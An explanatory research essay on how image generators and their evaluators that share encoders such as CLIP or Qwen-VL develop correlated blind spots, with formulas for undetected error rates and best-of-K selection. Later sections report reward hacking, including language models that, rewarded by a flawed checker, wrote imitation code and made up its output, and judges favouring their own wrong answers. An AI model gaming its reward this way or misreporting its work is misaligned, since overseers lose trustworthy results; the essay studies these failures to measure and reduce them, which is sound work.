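# Correlated blind spots between generative models and evaluators built on shared encoders

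## What image generators and their evaluators have in common

A text-to-image generator makes a picture from a written prompt. Developers usually score its pictures with a second model, an evaluator, which estimates how well the picture matches the prompt or how much people would like it. Both models usually start from an encoder, a pretrained network that turns text or images into vectors (lists of numbers) for other models to use. Good encoders are expensive to train, and most of the field uses the same few, so a generator and its evaluator often contain the same encoder or closely related ones. If that encoder has a blind spot, meaning a describable class of inputs on which it errs far more often than on others, the generator may draw the wrong picture and the evaluator may accept it.

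A generator that reads prompts through CLIP, the best known of these encoders, may respond to "a man not wearing a hat" with a man in a hat, as Park, Lee and colleagues noted in *Know "No" Better* (2025). Similarly, *TNG-CLIP* (2025) found that when given prompts of the form "A without B", Stable Diffusion, a widely used open generator, usually draws A and often draws B as well. Park and colleagues also tested CLIP on photographs of faces, each with two captions, one affirming an attribute such as glasses and one denying it. Across 40 attributes, CLIP picked the right caption 60.8% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The same model sorts photographs into 1,000 categories with 73.4% accuracy. An evaluator built on CLIP would therefore probably give the man in the hat a high score. This is an inference from the face test, and a model that generally fails on negation could still judge this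 particular image correctly.

### CLIP and CLIPScore

CLIP consists of two networks, one for text and one for images, which OpenAI trained together on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, describe how OpenAI gathered them: it ran 500,000 search queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs for each. During training the networks receive a batch of N pairs and turn each picture into a vector v and each caption into a vector c. The measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training raises the cosine for true pairs and lowers it for mismatched ones, by minimizing

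$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\cos(v_i,c_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\cos(v_i,c_j)/\tau)}$$

together with a mirror-image term in which pictures and captions change places. The constant τ controls how sharply the loss separates near misses from clear ones. In effect each picture has to find its own caption among the N in the batch.

A model can usually do this task while ignoring word order and the word "not". Among a few thousand random captions, the one about a man, a bench and a dog usually stands out by its nouns. The captions also contain few useful examples of negation. Park and colleagues found negation words in only 0.70% of captions in LAION-400M, a public collection of web pictures, and many of those words had nothing to do with what the picture showed (one caption concerned changing a car battery "without losing settings"). The count applies strictly to public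 re-creations of CLIP, such as OpenCLIP, which train on LAION data. OpenAI never released the pairs it used to train CLIP, though web captions are probably much alike in this respect.

CLIPScore turns the trained model into an evaluator. Hessel and colleagues designed it for judging captions of a given picture, and researchers on image generation later applied it in the other direction, to pictures made from a given prompt. The formula is

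$$\text{CLIPScore}(c,v) = 2.5 \times \max(\cos(c,v),\,0)$$

The factor 2.5 only rescales the score. Hessel and colleagues never saw a negative cosine and rarely saw one much above 0.4, so multiplying by 2.5 spreads the scores over the range from 0 to 1. A cosine of 0.30, for example, becomes a score of 0.75. Their standard version uses a small CLIP model, ViT-B/32, which turns the whole prompt into a single vector of 512 numbers and the whole picture into another. If the word "not" barely changes the prompt's vector, it can hardly affect the score.

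### How a prompt reaches the generator

Most current image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at a time over many steps until a picture remains. The network uses the prompt at every step to make the picture match it. *SelfEval* (Rambhatla and Misra, 2023) describes the usual arrangement, in which a pretrained text encoder turns the prompt into vectors and the network mixes them into its image features through cross-attention. In cross-attention, each region of the picture takes in a weighted blend of the prompt's vectors. Newer designs put text and image vectors into one sequence and process it with a single transformer.

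The text encoder normally stays frozen while the rest of the generator trains. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), a report on an open generator, compares the encoder to a sensor that limits the information available to every later component. The comparison is accurate for information the encoder discards, but it doesn't cover information that remains in the vectors and that the generator fails to use, which can also cause errors in the image.

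Even when Stable Diffusion and CLIPScore share the same CLIP, they use different outputs from it. Stable Diffusion uses only the text encoder, and takes one vector per token (a word or piece of a word) rather than the single pooled vector that CLIPScore uses. Hong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *TIE*, write these vectors as a matrix with one row per token position. They note that CLIP's text encoder reads strictly from left to right, so each token's vector cannot reflect the words after it. In "a man not wearing a hat", the vector for "hat" could therefore carry the negation, because "hat" comes after "not", but the vector for "man" could not.

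The generator thus receives more detail about the prompt than the evaluator compares, and it never runs CLIP's image encoder. If CLIPScore misjudges a count because the image encoder cannot tell five apples from six, that weakness does not directly affect the generator. A weakness in the text encoder can affect both, provided it appears in the separate token vectors as well as the pooled one. The difference between token vectors and a pooled vector also affects attempts to correct the text encoder's errors. *SpaceVLM* (2025) proposes a correction for negation that yields one vector per prompt, and tests it in GALIP, an older type of generator that accepts a single vector. It leaves extending the correction to Stable Diffusion's token vectors for future work. The distinction between generator and evaluator is only partial for SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, which take in a pooled CLIP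 vector as well as token vectors.

### Reward models and human preferences

CLIPScore involves no human judgment of generated pictures. A reward model does: it is an evaluator whose score serves to train a generator or to choose among its outputs, and developers usually fit it to choices made by people. Annotators see two pictures for the same prompt c and pick one. Call the preferred picture x_w and the other x_l. As Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, set out, the standard approach assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of that choice depends on the difference between two scores:

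$$P(x_w \succ x_l \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(x_w,c) - r(x_l,c)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Training makes the choices people made as probable as possible by adjusting the model r to minimize the average of −log σ(r(x_w,c) − r(x_l,c)) over the pairs.

This procedure uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing, and the reward model has no built-in score below which a picture counts as wrong. It can rank four pictures of men in hats without any sign that all four fail the prompt. A pair in which both pictures contain the same error also gives the model no information about that error. If a generator nearly always draws the hat, the reward model will learn about lighting and faces from comparisons among its pictures, but very little about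 hats. Su and colleagues add that the two pictures in a pair tend to differ in style, flaws and correctness all at once, so a model can predict the choice from appearance alone.

Once fitted, the reward model has two main uses. In best-of-K selection, the developer generates K candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the developer trains the generator to raise its average score, usually with a penalty for diverging too far from the original model.

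Other evaluators question a vision-language model (VLM), a language model that also accepts images, instead of comparing vectors. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, by Lin, Pathak and colleagues, presents VQAScore, which gives a VLM the picture, asks whether it shows the text of the prompt, and uses the probability of the answer "Yes" as the score. The language model can attend to every word of the question, so the prompt isn't compressed into one vector. VQAScore can still depend on CLIP, because Lin and colleagues' own model, CLIP-FlanT5, joins CLIP's image encoder to a language model called FlanT5. When CLIP-FlanT5 scores a picture from Stable Diffusion, which uses CLIP's text encoder, the generator and the evaluator both derive from CLIP but have no component in common.

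### One encoder in three places

An encoder can process a generator's prompts, supply the reward used in training or selection, and compute the score that the developers publish. When CLIP dominated, it commonly did all three. Stable Diffusion used it to encode prompts. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) lists several training methods whose rewards come from CLIP or its descendants. DRaFT used HPSv2 and PickScore, two versions of CLIP fine-tuned on human preferences, and DanceGRPO used HPSv2.1 together with CLIP itself. Lin and colleagues observe that text-to-image papers mostly reported CLIPScore.

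An error in the reward changes what the generator learns to draw, whereas an error in the published score affects only what readers believe about the generator. The reward and the published score can also share an error even when the generator encodes its prompts with an unrelated model. Training could then push the generator toward an error that the final benchmark does not detect.

Rambhatla and Misra object to using the same CLIP to encode a generator's prompts and to compute its reported scores, which they say biases the results. They compared two diffusion models, one with the text encoder of CLIP ViT-L/14 and the other with that of the larger OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, and scored both with each CLIP. The generators' ranking depended on which CLIP scored them. A bias toward generators that share the evaluator's encoder would produce this reversal. But the comparison covered only two generators,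 and evaluators of unequal skill could disagree for other reasons, so the result is stronger evidence that the choice of evaluator matters than of the reason it matters.

### Which systems share what

Generators released since 2025 often read prompts through a VLM. Qwen-Image, from Alibaba's Qwen team, uses a frozen Qwen2.5-VL. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) says the team chose this model because, unlike a pure language model, it has already learned to align language with images. Qwen-Image's successor uses the later Qwen3-VL, according to the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), and so does the generator described in *Mamoda2.5* (2026). FLUX.2, from the German company Black Forest Labs, reads prompts through a 24-billion-parameter VLM from Mistral, according to the company's announcement, *FLUX.2* (2025).

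Evaluators have changed in parallel. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) replaced the CLIP backbone of earlier preference models with Qwen2-VL. Hong, Kao and colleagues built the evaluator ArtifactReward by prompting Qwen2.5-VL to check whether a picture contains unrealistic flaws. *DiT-Reward* (2026) goes furthest by turning a generator into the reward model.

The table lists each system's encoder and the source for that information. For the older generators, and for PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward, the source is a later paper, not the makers' own report. The letters B, L, H and G mark CLIP models of increasing size.

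| System | Role | Encoder | Stated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Generator | Text half of CLIP-L | Park and colleagues (for CLIP) |
| SDXL | Generator | Text halves of CLIP-L and CLIP-G | Hong, Choi and colleagues |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Generator | Text halves of CLIP-L and CLIP-G, plus T5-XXL, a text-only encoder | Hong, Choi and colleagues (for CLIP) |
| FLUX.1 | Generator | T5-XXL, plus a pooled vector from CLIP-L | Ma and colleagues (for T5-XXL) |
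| Qwen-Image | Generator | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, frozen | *Qwen-Image Technical Report* |
| FLUX.2 | Generator | Mistral-3 24B VLM | Black Forest Labs |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 | Generator | Qwen3-VL, frozen | *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* |
| Mamoda2.5 | Generator | Qwen3-VL-8B | *Mamoda2.5* |
| CLIPScore | Evaluator | CLIP-B, both halves | Hessel and colleagues |
| PickScore | Evaluator | CLIP-H, fine-tuned | Lin and colleagues |
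| HPSv2 | Evaluator | CLIP, fine-tuned | Ma and colleagues |
| ImageReward | Evaluator | BLIP, fine-tuned | Ma and colleagues |
| VQAScore (CLIP-FlanT5) | Evaluator | Image half of CLIP, plus FlanT5 | Lin and colleagues |
| HPSv3 | Evaluator | Qwen2-VL-7B, fine-tuned | Ma and colleagues |
| ArtifactReward | Evaluator | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, prompted | Hong, Kao and colleagues |
| DiT-Reward | Evaluator | A generator's own transformer and text encoders | *DiT-Reward* |

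Two systems share exact weights when they contain the same trained numbers, which is rarer than the phrase "both use CLIP" suggests. Stable Diffusion 1.4 contains CLIP-L and the standard CLIPScore contains CLIP-B, so they do not share weights. Rambhatla and Misra use ViT-L/14 to score a diffusion model whose text encoder is also ViT-L/14, so that pair does. Qwen-Image and a prompted Qwen2.5-VL-7B judge would also share weights if both use the same release. This overlap is also partial, because for an ordinary text prompt the generator runs only the language side and takes the vectors of its last layer, while the judge also runs the vision encoder and answers in words. Any user of Qwen-Image could set up this pairing, but Hong, Kao and colleagues did not test it; they used their Qwen judge on another generator, Janus-Pro.

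Some generators and evaluators are linked more loosely, through models from the same family. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and CLIPScore use different sizes of CLIP, which OpenAI trained by the same method on the same dataset. PickScore and HPSv2 are further removed because fine-tuning on human choices changed their weights. HPSv3 and Qwen-Image use successive generations of Qwen-VL. Ma and colleagues, who built HPSv3, say they started from Qwen2-VL-7B. Su and colleagues name Qwen2.5-VL-7B instead, which would make HPSv3 a direct descendant of the model inside Qwen-Image, but the developers' account should take precedence. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a redesigned vision encoder and a language model initialized from Qwen2.5. How far errors persist from one generation to the next has to be tested and cannot be inferred from the shared family name.

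The weakest tie is through data alone. ImageReward starts from BLIP, a different image-and-text encoder, so it has no CLIP weights. But Ma and colleagues point out that preference models of its generation were trained mostly on pictures by Stable Diffusion and its variants. Such a model will have been trained on few examples of mistakes that Stable Diffusion doesn't make, or of successes it never achieves. The Qwen-Image report documents another kind of tie. Its developers used Qwen2.5-VL to caption training pictures, and used Chinese CLIP and SigLIP 2, two relatives of CLIP, to discard pictures that did not seem to match their original web captions. If the captioner regularly wrote "five" under pictures of six birds, the generator would learn to draw six birds when asked for five, and an evaluator from the captioner's family would probably make the same mistake. Replacing the generator's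 prompt encoder would not fix this error.

### From CLIP to vision-language models

The overlap between generators and evaluators may be moving from CLIP to vision-language models (VLMs) such as Qwen-VL. The trend is clear enough among generators. The Qwen-Image-2.0 report describes a shift among recent generators toward using VLMs to encode prompts, and *Boogu-Image-0.1* cites Ideogram 4.0 as a further example. Not all generators have made this change, and the gain from it can be small. *Mamoda2.5* trained four versions of its generator from scratch, pairing Qwen3-VL-8B and the text-only encoder umT5 with two ways of feeding in the prompt. On GenEval, a benchmark of objects, counts, colors and positions, Qwen3-VL trailed umT5 by 65.52 to 67.30 under cross-attention and led by about half a point when the text vectors joined the image sequence. *i1* (2026), which sets out an open recipe for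 generators, found that Qwen3-VL encoders did worse than Google's T5Gemma encoders, even when given Qwen-Image's instruction to attend to color, quantity and spatial relationships.

VLMs also serve as evaluators. The reward system in *WeLM-Image* (2026) consists of four separately trained VLMs, one of which checks prompts against criteria that include count, spatial relations and negation. Training them separately does not make them independent, since all four could start from the same backbone.

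How the two trends combine in a single product remains poorly documented. The Qwen-Image-2.0 report lists five reward models, for qualities such as aesthetics and agreement with the prompt, but does not name the network underlying any of them. It does disclose that a module based on Qwen3.5-9B rewrites the user's prompt before Qwen3-VL reads it, and that unnamed multimodal models supply the reward for the rewriting. Every stage of that pipeline may well use a Qwen model, but the report does not confirm this. Generators and evaluators are now clearly more likely to overlap through VLMs, but confirmed cases of one VLM both reading the prompt and judging the result are harder to find than the equivalent cases for CLIP.

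CLIP also remains in use. Hong, Choi and colleagues were still working to repair its text embeddings in October 2026, and in the same month *Negation without Confusion* (2026) tested a remedy for negation on generators from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to FLUX.1. CLIP's training method also survives in its successors. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the vision encoder of Qwen2.5-VL was first trained with a CLIP-style objective, and only then trained together with the language model to answer questions about images. The second stage may correct much of what the first neglects, so the shared training method is a reason to test for common errors but does not prove that they exist.

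### Generators that judge pictures themselves

The overlap is complete when the generator is its own evaluator. Rambhatla and Misra's SelfEval has a diffusion model evaluate itself without an outside encoder. It takes a real photograph and several captions, adds noise to the photograph, and computes how probable the photograph is under each caption as the generator removes the noise. The caption that makes the photograph most probable is the generator's answer, and the share of right answers is its score. This test can reveal the generator's blind spots because the right captions are known from a source outside the model. A generator that cannot distinguish five from six, for example, will choose wrong captions and lose points.

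*DiT-Reward* passes the prompt through the generator's frozen text encoders and a slightly noised version of the image through the generator's transformer, then learns from human preferences to turn the internal features into a score. The rationale is that a network that can draw a scene must already represent its composition and its fit to the prompt. If developers use the score to train the same generator, the generator and the evaluator process the prompt with identical text-encoder weights. When those encoders produce nearly the same vectors for "with a hat" and "without a hat", later layers can't fully recover the difference. Human preferences are the only outside correction, and they can correct only for distinctions that the frozen encoders preserve.

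A unified model, one network that both understands and generates images, could in principle grade its own images, but it does not have to. *WeLM-Image* describes a unified model that takes its rewards from separately trained VLMs.

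## Theory: how shared errors let flawed images through

A shared encoder is most harmful when it gives two prompts with different meanings almost the same vector. The generator then has little information to distinguish them, and an evaluator that compares vectors gives any picture almost the same score for both prompts.

### Prompts with nearly the same vector

CLIP scales its vectors to length 1, so the cosine between a picture's vector v and a prompt's vector c is their dot product. If two prompts have vectors c₁ and c₂ at an angle θ to each other, their scores for the same picture differ by

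$$|v\cdot c_1 - v\cdot c_2| = |v\cdot(c_1-c_2)| \le \lVert c_1-c_2\rVert = \sqrt{2-2\cos\theta}$$

The inequality holds because the dot product of a unit vector with another vector cannot exceed the other vector's length. The final step expands the squared distance, which is 1 + 1 − 2cos θ. The scores can differ by at most 0.14 for two prompts with a cosine similarity of 0.99, and by at most 0.49 when the similarity is 0.88.

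Neither limit forces the evaluator into a mistake. Hessel and colleagues rarely saw a picture and a caption with a cosine much above 0.4, so a limit of 0.49 excludes almost nothing in practice, and even 0.14 is about a third of the usual range. CLIP picks the right caption for a picture if that caption scores even slightly higher than the others.

Actual differences are probably far below the limit, because a picture reaches it only if its vector points exactly along c₁ − c₂. A random direction in 512 dimensions has a component of about 0.04 along any given line, which would give typical differences of 0.006 and 0.02. Picture vectors are not random, but the calculation shows how small the difference may be. Evaluating generated images is also harder than choosing between captions, because the evaluator compares several pictures for one prompt, and variations in lighting, framing and style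 can easily change the score by more than 0.006.

Closeness therefore makes confusion likely but not certain, and measurements support this. Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023), in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, generated pictures from pairs of prompts with different meanings and counted a pair as a failure if at least one picture matched the wrong prompt or neither. Failures became more common as the prompts' cosine similarity rose, and 65% of pairs failed at 0.88, their chosen threshold. *How and where does CLIP process negation?* (2024) examined the evaluator's side by comparing right and wrong captions that differed only in a negation. When the negation was in the wrong caption, the correlation between the captions' cosine similarity and CLIP's score on the item was −0.22, so closeness accounted for only about 5% of the variation in the score.

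CLIP can also give two sentences similar vectors that still differ in a consistent way. *Not Just What's There* (2026) plotted CLIP's vectors for sentences such as "there is a woman" and their negations, and each sentence lay close to its negation. Yet *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained a linear classifier on vectors from the text encoder's fourth layer, and the classifier separated plain captions from negated ones with at least 99% accuracy in every CLIP model tested. Both results can hold if negation shifts every sentence a short way in roughly the same direction. A classifier can easily learn to detect that shift, but the cosine with a picture reflects it only if pictures without the object also differ in that direction, and CLIP's training did little to make them differ that way. The classifier also used a middle layer, and the information was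 weaker in the late layers, closer to the vector that CLIPScore uses.

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that better training data cannot fully solve the problem, because one unit vector per input cannot represent enough information. In their proof for colors, the vector that best matches "car" and "ball", and least matches everything else, is the rescaled sum of the car and ball vectors. Coloring an object moves its vector slightly toward the vector for the color word. The sum then contains the same amounts of car, ball, red and black whichever object has which color. A red car with a black ball therefore gets the same vector as a black car with a red ball, and a scorer that uses only this vector cannot tell the two pictures apart.

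Kang and colleagues require "not a cat" to be less similar to "a cat" than any other text is. In their analysis, this makes the vectors for the two phrases exact opposites. But then "not a cat" and "not a dog" are only as similar as "a cat" and "a dog", even though nearly everything fits both negated phrases.

The proof applies to an idealized encoder. It assumes that each color suits both objects equally well, and it uses the best possible vector for naming objects, whereas a real encoder's vector only has to name them well enough. The requirement on negation is also debatable, since a man with a hat and a man without one look mostly alike. CLIP ViT-B/32 scored 22.2% on one test of matching colors to objects, where guessing gives 25%, and 71.3% on another, where guessing gives 50%, so real vectors probably keep some of the information that ideal ones would lose.

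All of this applies to the pooled vector, and therefore to CLIPScore. The token vectors that Stable Diffusion reads hold more information. Kang and colleagues trained a small network on the cosines between every token of a caption and every patch of a picture. Without changing CLIP, this raised accuracy on WhatsUp, a test of spatial relations, from 30.5% to 63.7%. The distance limit also doesn't carry over directly to a generator, because the trained network that turns token vectors into a picture can amplify small differences between them or suppress large ones.

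If the vectors coincide exactly, however, both models must fail. Suppose an encoder gives "five apples" and "six apples" identical vectors, token by token. The generator then produces the same distribution of pictures for both prompts. No picture can show both exactly five apples and exactly six, so the generator's success rates on the two prompts add up to at most 100%, and its error rate averaged over the two prompts is at least 50%. An evaluator that uses the same vectors gives a picture the same score for both prompts. If it accepts a picture of six apples for "six apples", it also accepts that picture for "five apples".

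### The rate of undetected flaws

Real encoders lose distinctions by degrees, and they lose some more than others, so the useful quantity is an average over prompts. Let g(c) be the share of the generator's pictures for prompt c that are wrong, and let m(c) be the evaluator's miss rate, the share of those wrong pictures that it accepts. A picture for prompt c is then both wrong and accepted with probability g(c)m(c). Averaged over prompts, this gives

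$$E[g\,m] = E[g]\,E[m] + \mathrm{Cov}(g,m)$$

The equation rearranges the definition of covariance, so it requires no assumption about either model. The product E[g]E[m] is the rate a developer would expect if the evaluator's misses were unrelated to which prompts the generator does badly on. The covariance corrects for any such relationship, and it is positive when both models do badly on the same prompts.

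An invented example shows how large the correction can be. Suppose 70% of prompts describe plain scenes, and on these the generator errs 10% of the time and the evaluator misses 10% of the errors. The other 30% involve counts and negations, and on these the generator errs 70% of the time and the evaluator misses 60% of the errors.

| Prompts | Share of prompts | Generator's error rate | Evaluator's miss rate | Wrong and accepted |
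|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain scenes | 70% | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Counts and negations | 30% | 70% | 60% | 42% |
| All prompts | 100% | 28% | 25% | 13.3% |

If the generator's and evaluator's errors were independent, 28% × 25% = 7.0% of pictures would be wrong but accepted. The true rate is 13.3%, and the 6.3-point difference is the covariance between the generator's error rate and the evaluator's miss rate across prompts. Out of 1,000 pictures, 280 are wrong and the evaluator accepts 133 of them, of which 126 come from prompts involving counts and negations. It therefore misses 47.5% of the errors, even though its miss rate averaged over prompts is 25%.

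An evaluator unrelated to the generator can still let through more flawed images than a correlated one if it misses enough errors. With the same numbers, an unrelated evaluator that missed half of all errors on every prompt would let through 28% × 50% = 14.0%, slightly more than the correlated one.

The miss rate has to be measured on the generator's own mistakes. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, argues that when language models check each other's answers, a checker can catch random errors very well and still accept most of the errors its own generator tends to make. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, multiply the generator's error rate by the share of its actual errors that the checker accepts. In the example that is 28% × 47.5%, which again gives 13.3%. Their formula has no separate covariance term because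 the second factor already includes the covariance.

A positive covariance can arise even when the generator and evaluator share no components. Crowded scenes could be hard for any generator to draw and any evaluator to check. Better generators may also make errors that are harder to see. Rajput and colleagues had OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini check math solutions from Qwen2.5 models of increasing size. Its miss rate rose from 12% for the smallest model to 55% for the 14-billion-parameter one, and was roughly level among the largest. The generators and the checker came from different companies, so a closer relationship between them cannot explain the rise. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 checkers with 15 generators and found that weak generators make surface errors, such as self-contradictions, that are easy to reject, which likely explains the rise. Both experiments used text, but a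 picture with six well-drawn apples instead of five is plausibly harder to reject than one with a melted bowl.

Adding a second evaluator helps less than the average miss rate would imply. Suppose the developer in the example also requires approval from a second evaluator, which has the same miss rate as the first on each group of prompts and errs independently of it within each group. Multiplying the averages gives 28% × 25% × 25% = 1.75% of pictures that are wrong but accepted by both. The true figure is 7.6%, almost all of it from counts and negations, where 70% × 60% × 60% = 25% of pictures are wrong but accepted by both.

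Han works out the general case for k checks that must all accept. If each wrong answer has its own probability α of passing any one check, the share of wrong answers that pass all k is E[αᵏ]. As k grows, this shrinks more slowly than (E[α])ᵏ, the share expected if the checks were independent. The wrong answers that pass the early checks are mostly those with a high α, so they usually pass the later ones too. In one of Han's calculations, half of the answers are wrong, each check passes 30% of the wrong ones, and two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. After five checks, 4.7% of accepted answers are wrong, compared with 0.24% if the checks were independent. After ten, the figures are 1.8% and 0.0006%.

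Errors that no check ever catches limit how far additional checks can lower the error rate among accepted answers. If half of the answers are wrong and every check misses the same tenth of those, about 9% of the accepted answers will be wrong however many checks the developer adds. Researchers often express this kind of loss as an effective number of evaluators, meaning the number of fully independent evaluators that would carry the same information.

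### What selection does to the error

Best-of-K selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of K candidates, favors pictures that the evaluator overrates. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyze the effect by splitting the score of candidate k into

$$s_k = q_k + b + e_k$$

where q is the quality the score should measure, b is an offset that is the same for every candidate of the prompt, and e is the remaining error. The offset raises or lowers all the scores together, so it cannot change which picture wins, and it can be set aside.

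The analysis assumes that the error e averages zero over the pictures the generator would draw for the prompt. It also assumes that e is sub-Gaussian, meaning that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v, in the sense that E[exp(λe)] ≤ exp(λ²v/2) for every real number λ. The K candidates do not have to be independent.

The chosen picture's error cannot exceed the largest error among the candidates, so it is enough to limit the largest. For any λ > 0,

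$$e^{\lambda E[\max_k e_k]} \le E\big[e^{\lambda \max_k e_k}\big] \le \sum_{k=1}^{K} E\big[e^{\lambda e_k}\big] \le K e^{\lambda^2 v/2}$$

The first step is Jensen's inequality, the second replaces the largest of K positive terms with their sum, and the third applies the assumption about the tails. Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives E[max e] ≤ ln K/λ + λv/2. The right side is smallest at λ = √(2 ln K/v), which yields

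$$E[\text{overstatement of the chosen picture}] \le \sqrt{2v\ln K}$$

With v = 1, the limit is 1.67 for K = 4, 2.35 for K = 16 and 2.88 for K = 64. Going from 4 to 64 candidates raises it by only 73%. Afrin and Shihab also show that the chosen picture's expected quality falls short of the best candidate's by at most twice this limit.

The actual overstatement is usually smaller than the limit. If all 16 candidates are equally good and their errors are independent and normal with variance 1, the expected overstatement is about 1.77. If quality varies as much as error does, the winner's score is about 2.50 above average, and half of that lead reflects real quality. Selection with a flawed evaluator can therefore still yield better pictures, even when the scores overstate the improvement by a factor of two. Afrin and Shihab ran simulations of this kind with 120 combinations of settings and found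 that the average overstatement never exceeded 56% of the limit.

The quantity v depends on both the evaluator and the generator, because it describes the evaluator's errors on that generator's candidates. Averaging several evaluators reduces the part of v that comes from their separate mistakes but not the part that comes from errors they all share, and the size of that shared error cannot be determined from how much the evaluators agree. The assumption about tails holds for some v whenever the error has a limited range, but it can fail to be useful when an evaluator is nearly always accurate and occasionally very wrong, because v must then be much larger than the error's ordinary variance. Training is even harder to account for, because it changes which images the generator produces, and errors that averaged zero at the start may not do so later.

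With an evaluator that only accepts or rejects, the developer can redraw until a picture passes. If the evaluator in the earlier example accepts every correct picture, the final picture for a prompt with a count or a negation is wrong 58% of the time, compared with 70% without an evaluator. An evaluator that missed only 25% of errors on these prompts would lower this to 37%. The shared weakness therefore removes most of the benefit of selection on prompts that the generator usually gets wrong.

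### Indifference, preference and side effects

An evaluator can let a flaw through without encouraging it, if its score does not depend on the flaw or on anything that goes with it. It encourages the flaw if the flaw itself raises the score. In an intermediate case, the flaw does not affect the score directly, but a feature that makes the flaw more likely raises it. For example, an evaluator that cannot count may give higher scores to still lifes that look rich and full, and fuller bowls tend to have too many apples.

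The effect on a generator can be calculated for reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength β for diverging from the original model. At the optimum, training multiplies each picture's probability by a factor proportional to exp(s/β), where s is the picture's score. Suppose that 30% of the pictures for a prompt have the flaw, and that their scores have the same distribution as the other pictures' scores, but shifted up by d. Training then multiplies the odds of the flaw by exp(d/β). With d = 0, the share of flawed pictures stays at 30%, so training doesn't correct the flaw. The share rises to 54% with d = β and to 76% with d = 2β, whether the higher scores come from the flaw itself or from something that accompanies it.

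If an encoder's vector for a prompt barely changes when a word is added, an evaluator built on that encoder can score a flawed image above a correct one. Suppose v_a and v_b are the vectors of pictures with and without a hat. When the prompt vector changes from c₁ to c₂, the difference between the pictures' scores changes by (v_a − v_b)·(c₂ − c₁), which is small if the two prompt vectors are nearly the same. The evaluator therefore ranks pictures in nearly the same way for both prompts. For "a man wearing a hat", CLIP will usually score the picture with the hat higher. If "a man not wearing a hat" has almost the same vector, the picture with the hat is likely to score higher there too. Counting may work differently. If CLIP scores pictures of five and six apples about equally whether the prompt asks for five or six, the evaluator won't favor the wrong count.

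When image generators ignore "not", they mostly fail to leave out the excluded object. *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (2026) compared pictures from paired prompts, one asking for an object and one excluding it. Models drew the object under both prompts in 8–19% of pairs and only partly suppressed it in a further 9–25%. Cases where the object appeared only when the prompt excluded it made up 0.00% of more than 450,000 evaluations. CLIP contributed to the automatic scoring, but a blinded study with nine human annotators supported both findings. Such a generator produces some pictures with the excluded lamp and some without, so an evaluator that scores pictures with the lamp higher can shift the balance toward them.

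Experiments with text most clearly separate errors that an evaluator ignores from errors that are a side effect of what it rewards. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained language models on arithmetic with a checker that was correct except that it accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models added it and mostly went on reasoning correctly. When it was "python", they wrote imitation code and made up its output. The checker ignored wrong arithmetic equally in both cases, but only the reward for "python" led the models to stop doing the arithmetic. Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), reports final accuracies of 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% with a fully correct checker.

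Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, found the same division in a task where a program can compute the true score. Their models explained why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. One evaluator rewarded explanations whose cited facts were sufficient to settle the decision. It did not penalize irrelevant facts, and including them made sufficiency easier to reach, so the models filled their explanations with them. In one run the evaluator's score ended at 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Another evaluator checked only whether the stated decision was right. Nearly every explanation passed, 137 of 150 training steps gave the model nothing to learn from, and the true score ended at 0.714, within measurement error of its starting value.

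An indifferent evaluator does not push quality down, but it can still do harm because it does not stop quality from drifting. In a repeat with different software, a run with the decision-only evaluator finished 0.094 below a run trained on the true score, about as far below as the run that had learned to pad.

### Whether exploitation requires a shared encoder

A generator can exploit some of an evaluator's errors even when the two have entirely unrelated encoders. The selection limit includes K and v but no term for where the errors come from. If the generator sometimes produces pictures that the evaluator overrates, selection will favor them, and training will make them more common. According to Gupta and Joshi, a wrongly accepted output is exploitable when the generator can produce whatever triggers the acceptance often enough for training to reinforce it.

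Even before training, a generator that shares the evaluator's blind spot makes many of the images the evaluator wrongly accepts, so training does not have to discover them. Egashira and colleagues found that the damage from a trigger depended mainly on how often the associated behavior appeared before training and how well it agreed with correct answers. Harmful behavior that was rare at the start usually faded, because training on the correct part of the signal made it rarer still. But if every candidate has the flaw, such as the hat, the scores provide no comparison with images that lack it, so training can neither increase the flaw nor remove it.

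Some direct evidence suggests that sharing matters beyond what difficulty explains. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models that answer questions about medical images judged wrong answers from six models, with the source of each answer hidden. After the analysis adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how easy each model's errors were to accept, judges were still more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own. A model judging its own answers is the extreme case of sharing, so the effect of a single shared encoder could be much smaller.

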